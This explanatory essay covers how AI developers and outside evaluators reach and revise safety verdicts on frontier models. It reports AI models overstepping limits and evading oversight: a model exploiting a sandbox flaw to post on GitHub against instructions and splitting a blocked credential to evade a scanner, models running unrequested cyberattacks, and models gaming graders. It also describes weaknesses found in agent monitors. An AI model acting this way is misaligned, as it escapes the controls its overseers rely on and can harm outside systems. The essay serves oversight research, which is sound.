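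Members of a separate critical team must review every report but can decide for themselves whether to object, so their objections can be sincere even though their role is assigned. Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team already had this role when the company assessed Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its members hadn't written the capability report, so they had less reason to defend it. But they worked for the same company, and Anthropic hasn't published enough of their criticism for outsiders to tell whether it has ever changed a verdict. Such a team also needs several days with the final results, because it can do little more than correct the wording if it receives them the evening before the decision.

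### Options between pass and fail

When evidence is inconclusive, a team that can only pass or fail a model has to claim more than it knows or default to the verdict that the burden of proof favors. A third option is to release the model with the safeguards it would need if it were over the threshold.

Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a "precautionary, provisional action". It hadn't determined that the model was over the Level 3 threshold, but it couldn't rule that out. Opus 4 had performed better than its predecessor on tasks related to acquiring dangerous viruses, and several outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic did rule out the need for Level 4. It also judged that the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, didn't need Level 3 and kept it at Level 2.

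Extending the earlier release condition shows when precautions are worthwhile. As before, a false fail carries a loss of 1 and a false pass a loss of 99. Suppose extra safeguards add a loss of 0.2 whether or not the model is dangerous, and prevent 90 percent of the harm if it is. Releasing with safeguards then has the lowest expected loss when the probability of danger is between about 0.2 and 7.3 percent. If the safeguards prevent only half the harm, the range shrinks to between about 0.4 and 1.6 percent. A developer that takes precautions therefore needs good evidence about its safeguards, even if it needs less evidence about the model.

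A developer can also keep taking precautions instead of finding out whether they are needed. Four months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic took the same precaution with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and again left the question open. This was defensible, because the safeguards already existed and the company could spend its testers' time on other risks. But users have to put up with protections that may be unnecessary, and if the safeguards fail, nobody knows how much danger they were preventing.

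In the example, more testing would still be worthwhile. At a 4 percent probability of danger, releasing with the better safeguards has an expected loss of 0.60. The expert trial described earlier would reduce it to 0.31, because the team could withhold the model if the trial flagged it. A developer can keep the question open by giving each precautionary verdict an expiry date and naming the person who must resolve it.

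In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. At the same time, it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls, according to Reuters (August 2026), in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. This let the company act on the possibility without having to claim that it was true. OpenAI made a firm designation 25 days later.

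After the designation, OpenAI still released the model, but limited access to its cyber capabilities. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing Astra more widely in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

The release of GPT-6 Astra depended on its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which screen for dangerous activity, switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that Astra completed a simulated attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The test doesn't show how often the classifiers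 would have stopped these attacks, but it does show that refusing dangerous requests isn't enough, because the model can attack without being asked.

OpenAI reportedly shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of a similar problem. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Restricting a dangerous ability to vetted users works when the danger comes from what other users might ask for, but less well when the model may exceed its instructions whoever is using it. This may be why OpenAI limited access to the earlier model but held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

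### Monitoring and reasons to reopen

A verdict stays open only if someone is looking for evidence against it and has agreed to act on that evidence. In the example of the two teams, South had written that it would reopen its verdict if any score doubled. A complete trigger would also specify who must respond, by when, and what happens to the model in the meantime. Without a trigger agreed in advance, the team has to decide whether new evidence matters just after committing to the verdict that the evidence challenges.

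OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company reopened a verdict on internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and a limited number of staff could use it under monitoring. In one task, it was told to post its results only to Slack. The task's public instructions were to submit results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and submitted them there. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled it when needed.

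OpenAI paused access because its existing tests hadn't caught such behaviour. It then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. Earlier controls had judged actions one at a time, and each step in a harmful sequence can look acceptable by itself.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed cases was a command to end every process the model had permission to end, which did no damage because it timed out. The replay is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards knowing about such failures. A fairer test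 would include situations the designers hadn't seen.

Pausing the model couldn't undo what it had already done. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. This spread was harmless in a contest to train a small language model, but it would matter if a model had published a stolen password.

OpenAI reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), it found on the same day that its agents had probably carried out the previous week's attack on Hugging Face. The attack shows that a developer can monitor one use of its models closely and miss something serious in another. It doesn't show that the new monitor had failed, because the attack came from a cybersecurity evaluation.

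Even effective monitoring can disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's first version did so too often, and the company has been adjusting it since. Each adjustment that reduces interruptions could let more misbehaviour through, so each should be tested separately.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator with a week of access usually sends prompts to a model over the internet. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, often in its offices, with access to internal systems, documents and staff. Embedding can help especially when testing time is short, because an evaluator who already knows the company's tools can start testing a new model on the first day.

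In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found that changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that activity was much less likely to be monitored. Another fault left the work of subordinate agents unmonitored. METR described the first weakness as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, so a longer remote test might never have found it.

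METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers initially had two days on site and were invited back twice, for six days in total. Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on embedded assessments that the researchers couldn't question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by about 1,200 agents, and the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

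The extra visits helped because the researchers could ask how OpenAI had assembled its data and request a fuller set of transcripts. But the visits depended on new invitations, so OpenAI decided how long it would be investigated.

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators continuous access, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Developers constantly change their models and internal software, so a safeguard that works in March may fail in June. Serious incidents would trigger a special investigation, and the evaluator could take unresolved concerns to the board. The evaluator would no longer have to fit every question into the days before a launch. The developer would still need a verdict by some date, but the evaluator could correct it in the next report.

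Continuous assessment burdens both developers and evaluators. Developers have to vet the evaluators, provide equipment and assign staff to help them. Evaluation organisations are small, and every person they station at a developer cannot test other models before release. Developers that volunteer also risk exposing failures that less open competitors can keep private.

### What developers have put in place

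In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded evaluators employee-like access, and Anthropic has come closer to providing it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six people on the team have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can object to redactions publicly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, has more limited access and needs permission to publish.

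The first report on this work, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed in November that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know they are relying on its judgment.

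METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The meaning of that term is disputed, but a developer could agree in advance to conduct a new assessment by a set date if an embedded evaluator reaches such a conclusion.

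OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, due to start in early December, and says the access isn't "employee-like". Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can't publish results about that model, but the full report will go to a board safety committee.

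The plans for METR are less settled. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI intends to let METR look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment of its monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's.

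Critics have focused on contact with staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that assessors couldn't read internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list, and it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

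These restrictions limit informal conversation with employees, which is one of the main benefits of being on site. An employee who thinks a team ignored a late result might mention it over lunch but not in a meeting arranged by management. Apollo can at least report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, so readers know that a gap exists.

### Independence over a long stay

Evaluators who stay for months learn how the company works, but they may also come to share its assumptions. They make friends with the people they assess, hope for renewed access and may want a job at the company. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, covers its computing costs and decides on requests for further access.

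Evidence from auditing suggests that keeping stays short has its own risks. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more likely in an auditor's first three years with a client, and found no increase after a long relationship. New auditors may not know the business well enough to notice what is wrong. Embedded evaluators probably have a similar but much shorter learning period, so replacing the whole team every few months would discard knowledge just as it became useful. Replacing one or two people at a time would keep most of that knowledge and bring in someone who doesn't yet see the company's habits as normal.

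Who chooses and pays the evaluator may matter more than the length of the stay. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had previously chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment there, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. The auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of choosing one's own auditor. A smokestack reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgment about a model's behaviour.

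Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and there are too few qualified organisations to assign them at random. Developers could pay into a common fund and agree to fixed terms, so that an evaluator that reported bad results wouldn't lose money or access. They could also adopt a US banking rule that makes senior examiners wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues cite the rule mainly as a model for stopping evaluators from taking secrets to a competitor. If it also covered jobs at the developer being evaluated, evaluators would be less likely to soften a report in the hope of being hired.

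## How to judge the quality of a safety decision

Both careful and careless verdicts can precede an uneventful release or a disaster. Suppose one model has a 2 percent chance of causing a serious failure in its first year and another has a 20 percent chance. The first has a 98 percent chance of a year without serious failure and the second has an 80 percent chance, so a quiet year favours the lower risk by only about 1.2 to 1. Someone who initially thought a particular model was equally likely to have either level of risk would, after a quiet year, put a 55 percent probability on the lower one. It would take 15 quiet releases to favour the lower risk by 19 to 1. A single serious failure is more informative, because it favours the higher risk by 10 to 1.

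People judge decisions by their results, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor operated on a man with heart pain, knowing that 8 percent of patients die from the operation. The students rated the decision an average of 0.85 when the man recovered and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, they rated decisions with good outcomes 0.70 points higher. In another of the five studies, students said that outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings, but outcomes affected them anyway.

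Each student in the first experiment rated both versions of a case. Many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, preregistered their tests and found the bias again.

Outcomes can sometimes help in judging a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, and give space shuttle accidents as an example. Outsiders see only part of an AI developer's evidence, so a serious failure gives them a fair reason to suspect that someone ignored a warning. Once they have read the full internal record, the failure should affect their opinion of the decision much less.

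### What a reviewer can check at the time

The easiest way to avoid outcome bias is to judge the decision before anyone knows the outcome. Reviewers can do this if the team writes down its reasoning when it decides. The table shows an invented example of such a record for a model that staff want to use internally.

| Entry | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is snapshot 14 safe enough for staff use? | Whether the company later stretched the verdict to cover public release |
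| Threshold | At most a 1 percent chance of severe harm, set on 3 March | Whether the limit moved after results came in |
| Evidence | 72 clean runs; expert trial due on 20 March | Whether the team decided before reading a result it could have had |
| Alternatives | Wait for the trial, or limit access to 50 people | Whether the team overlooked a cheap precaution |
| Dissent | One of five reviewers estimates 3 percent, because every run used the same scaffold | Whether anyone answered the objection |
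| Uncertainty | Team estimate of 0.6 percent; reopen if a new scaffold exposes a failure | Whether the team reopened the verdict when it had promised to |

A complete record can still support the wrong conclusion. The team's figure of 0.6 percent follows from 72 clean runs only if its starting estimate was 10 percent and the runs were independent. The record should therefore include the starting estimate and the reasons for it.

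In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR separately graded whether Anthropic had given enough information for each major claim and whether the reasoning supported it, then stated whether it agreed with the claim. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and found the information sufficient, but it found significant problems in the reasoning.

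METR also found problems outside the staff survey. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that a model could speed up AI progress dramatically without full automation, for instance by running and analysing every experiment while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields. METR thought this was likely to be right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it. METR also suggested adding an answer option for a probability below 1 percent to make the survey more informative.

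METR's grades also show how hard it is to exclude hindsight. METR wrote that it would probably have classed some of the problems as critical if outside evidence had not built up after the release. That evidence is useful for estimating the risk from Opus 4.6, but Anthropic didn't have it in February, so the evidence can't make the February decision any better. A reviewer could avoid this difficulty by giving one grade based on what the developer could have known at the time and another based on everything learned since.

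### Whether the confidence follows from the tests

The critique of the Claude Opus 4.8 system card is mostly about this last step. Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk (the risk of catastrophe from a model acting on goals its developer didn't intend) as "very low". The critique gives three reasons to doubt that the tests justify that much confidence.

Anthropic wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8 because the model was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview. One objection to this comparison is that Opus 4.8 scored higher on two biological tests, one on designing DNA that evades safety screening and another on predicting the behaviour of RNA sequences. Anthropic discounted both results, but the reason it has since given applies only to the DNA test. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it plans to drop that test because it increasingly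 doubts that high-scoring designs would work biologically. It still uses an RNA test.

Another objection is that written reasoning shows only part of what a model is doing. In about 0.1 percent of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity in a sample of episodes and found signs in about 5 percent that the model was thinking about a grader. A model can think about a grader without trying to exploit it, so the critique instead compares the 0.1 percent with the roughly 0.5 percent of episodes whose internal activity suggested exploitation. Anthropic warns that this last figure depends on how it worded its analysis and includes some harmless cases. The written reasoning therefore probably missed a good deal, but the amount is unknown.

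Another objection in the critique concerns the judges. Opus 4.7, the immediate predecessor of Opus 4.8, summarised the training transcripts and scored some of the tests, and a version of it conducted some of the simulated conversations. Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might inherit Opus 4.7's biases and checked whether the judge favoured text labelled as Claude's, but two models can make the same mistake without favouritism. If two judges each miss 20 percent of bad transcripts, 4 percent will get past both when their errors are independent, but the full 20 percent will when their blind spots are identical. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, an outside testing company, also examined Opus 4.8, which partly answers the objection, though they covered fewer scenarios than Anthropic did.

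The objection about the judges is the most damaging because it affects many of the results. None of the three objections shows what the rating should have been. Anthropic didn't attach a number to "very low", so a reader can't tell how much weaker the evidence would have to be before the rating changed. Both sides could have tested a range such as 0.01 to 0.1 percent.

### Scoring verdicts after the event

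Once outcomes are known, a developer can count its false passes and false fails. It can also check whether its evaluators' probability estimates were well calibrated, meaning that serious failures occurred in about 10 percent of the cases they gave a 10 percent chance, about 30 percent of the cases they gave a 30 percent chance, and so on.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how close forecasts came to what happened. An event that occurs counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. The score is the average squared difference between forecast and result, so lower is better. Say that three of ten released models have serious failures. A team that gave every model a 10 percent chance of failure has an error of 0.9 on each of the three and 0.1 on each of the other seven:

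(3 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.25

A team that gave every model 30 percent does better:

(3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21

The second team is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide which models to withhold. A third team that gave 70 percent to the three models that failed and 10 percent to the rest would score 0.034. Evaluators need to tell dangerous models from safe ones as well as get the overall rate right.

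The Brier score barely penalizes a team for ignoring the risk of a rare disaster. If the true chance of failure is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where the second term is the penalty for a wrong forecast. When the true risk is 2 percent, a team that forecasts no risk gets a penalty of only 0.0004, while a team that forecasts 20 percent gets 0.0324, about 80 times as much. But forecasting no risk is the more dangerous mistake when a false pass does far more harm than a false fail. A logarithmic score handles this better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so a team that forecast zero risk gets an infinite penalty if the model fails.

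### Why the scores are hard to trust

With only ten cases, a well-calibrated team can look overconfident through bad luck. If the team correctly gives each model a 10 percent chance of failure, three or more of the ten will still fail about 7 percent of the time. The problem is worse with smaller risks. A developer that puts the risk at 1 percent per release when it is really 5 percent still has a 36 percent chance of 20 releases without a failure. By Wald's test, it would need 72 releases in a row without a failure before the evidence favoured 1 percent over 5 percent by 19 to 1. At ten releases a year, that takes more than seven years.

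By then, the models, the safeguards and probably the evaluators would have changed. A good record with chatbots that answer questions is weak evidence of good verdicts on models that work unsupervised for days. The developer could score only its most recent verdicts, but then it would have even fewer to score.

Undetected failures can make the worse forecaster look better. If only one of the three failures in the earlier example is detected, the team that said 10 percent scores 0.09 and the team that said 30 percent scores 0.13, which reverses their ranking.

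Anthropic's cybersecurity tests provide an example of a late discovery. Anthropic (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests where a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It used AI agents for the search because of the volume and because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January, seven months earlier.

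Failures may become harder to detect. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, warns that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release, and some may remain unnoticed afterwards because a model can wrongly pass an evaluation without anyone ever misusing it.

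Withheld models produce no outcomes from public use. Similarly, banks never learn whether the loan applicants they rejected would have repaid. If a developer releases six models it considers safe and withholds four it considers dangerous, it can observe failures only among the six. A developer that withheld all ten would have no false passes and no visible false fails, however safe the models were.

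Evaluators can sometimes check a fail without releasing the model, because further tests can measure what the model can do. OpenAI's first finding on Astra left open whether the model had reached the Critical threshold, and further tests settled the question within a month. A limited release to trusted partners also provides some evidence, though vetted partners are unlikely to misuse the model.

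Evaluators can get feedback sooner by also forecasting smaller events. Before each release, they could estimate the chance that an outside tester will double any capability score within 30 days, or that monitoring will catch the model getting around a restriction in its first week. Twenty questions per model would give a team 100 forecasts to score after five releases. An evaluator who is consistently overconfident on these questions shouldn't be trusted when they claim that a catastrophe is very unlikely, though one who forecasts them well might still be bad at predicting catastrophes.

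### From "very low" to "low"

Revisions are also evidence about earlier verdicts, and Anthropic made an important one in August 2026. It had described alignment risk as "very low" since *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a practice run for the kind of assessment that its policy might later require.

| Date | Subject | Alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
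| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "Low" in the summary, corrected to "very low" on 25 June |
| 24 July 2026 | Fable 5, as described in the Opus 5 system card | Very low |
| 14 August 2026 | All models covered by the August risk report | Low |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

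The June entry was an editing error. Anthropic changed the summary to match the detailed section, so it hadn't changed its mind. Until then, the summary and the full text gave readers different verdicts, which a single official record would have prevented.

The August change followed two disclosures described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was meant to have internet access. In both cases, the testers had deliberately switched off the model's cyber safeguards.

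In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic explains that it raised the rating because the incidents had made it less certain, even though it believed that its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation". A higher rating can be consistent with that belief. Suppose a company is 90 percent sure that its safety argument is sound, and that the risk is 0.1 percent if the argument is sound and 5 percent if it isn't. The overall risk is then about 0.6 percent. If an unexpected incident cuts the company's confidence to 70 percent, the overall risk rises to about 1.6 percent, although the company still thinks the argument is probably right.

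Whether the earlier rating was a mistake depends on what Anthropic could have known at the time. If the evidence appeared only in the summer, "very low" could have been reasonable in the spring and "low" reasonable in August. If the evidence already existed in the spring and Anthropic could have found it with reasonable effort, that would count against the earlier rating.

Some of the evidence behind the August revision already existed when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February with a risk rating of "very low but not negligible". The January incident involved an early version of that model, so Anthropic could have read the transcript before the release. Finding it might not have changed the verdict, since in April Anthropic knew of a few dozen significant incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview and still rated the risk "very low". The August revision therefore looks mainly like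 proper updating on new evidence, though the earlier search for evidence also had a real gap. There is no sign that a deadline caused the gap.

The new rating was also provisional. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the August report, notes that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK institute's incident when it published the report. Raising the rating before reading the transcripts is sensible when waiting would leave an overconfident verdict in place, but lowering it before reading them would be harder to defend.

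A different revision in the same report is a clearer case of error. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block dangerous biological requests were off for contractors for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, adds that Anthropic had not noticed this earlier. In April, Anthropic had called the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", but by September it called the risk low. The earlier verdicts relied on a safeguard that wasn't fully working, and Anthropic could have checked it. Relying on it would have been a flaw in the decision even if nobody had sent a dangerous request.

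One revision can't show whether a developer is generally overconfident, but a series might. If an estimate takes account of everything the evaluators know, they shouldn't expect it to rise or fall on average. For example, if an estimate of 1 percent has a 10 percent chance of rising to 5 percent, it must fall to an average of about 0.56 percent in the other cases. A developer whose ratings of the same model nearly always rise later is probably starting too low. The table can't be used for this test as it stands, because most of its rows concern different models, and newer models may be more dangerous. Only the change between July and August clearly applies to the same models.

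Broad ratings also hide smaller changes. LinuxArena tests whether a model can complete a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing, and Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well on it as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had strengthened its monitor in the meantime, and argued that the new model was not significantly better at undermining the oversight it would actually face. It acknowledged that its evidence was somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5, because staff had used the new model less. It kept the rating at "low". That may be right, but a reader can't tell from such a broad rating whether the estimated risk stayed the same or doubled.

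### An experiment with planted faults

Researchers can't tell from real releases how much time pressure affects verdicts, because developers may rush the models they are least worried about, and nobody knows for certain which verdicts were wrong. Researchers could solve both problems with an experiment in which they train faults into some models, leave others sound, and randomly assign evaluation teams short or long deadlines.

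The time windows should be realistic. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, and the EU's code of practice mentions 20, so the study might compare five, ten and 20. The faults should also vary: one model might pursue a hidden goal, another might misbehave only when a tool breaks, and a third might come with testing software that wrongly reports low scores. Teams must not know how many of the models are faulty, or they could do well by failing every model.

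This design would measure the total effect of a shorter window, including the effect of having less evidence. To isolate the effect of pressure on judgment, the researchers need a second comparison in which every team gets the same finished test results and the same number of working hours. They would tell half the teams that a verdict is due on Friday and the other half that they can ask for another week. If the teams with the Friday deadline still passed more faulty models, a lack of evidence couldn't explain the difference.

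Each evaluator should privately record a probability every day. The researchers could then see when each person settled on an answer and what it was. To measure how firmly evaluators hold their answers, the researchers could give them an important new result on the last day and compare how far each estimate moved with how far it should have moved. Half of these late results should be reassuring, so that the researchers can distinguish reluctance to reconsider from a general tendency to pass models.

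The main obstacle is the number of audits the study needs. If teams with little time catch half the faults and teams with more time catch three-quarters, the study needs about 58 audits of faulty models in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. It also needs audits of sound models to measure how often teams fail them by mistake. Each team could audit several models, but the study would then need more audits in total, because audits by the same team aren't fully independent. AI agents could do the audits cheaply, but they can't show how tired people facing a launch date behave.

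Researchers have already tried parts of this design. In a blind auditing game at Anthropic in 2025, four teams investigated a model without knowing that its trainers had given it a hidden goal. The three teams that found the goal had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, since three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate from about 19 to 99 percent. The exercise also compared kinds of access rather than deadlines.

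*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, tested whether the company's pre-release auditing methods can catch a deliberately bad model (listed in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Alignment Science Blog*). As the title implies, an overt saboteur is easier to catch than a subtle fault. A deadline is more likely to matter when the fault is subtle, because the first day's results look reassuring and the team has to decide whether to keep looking.
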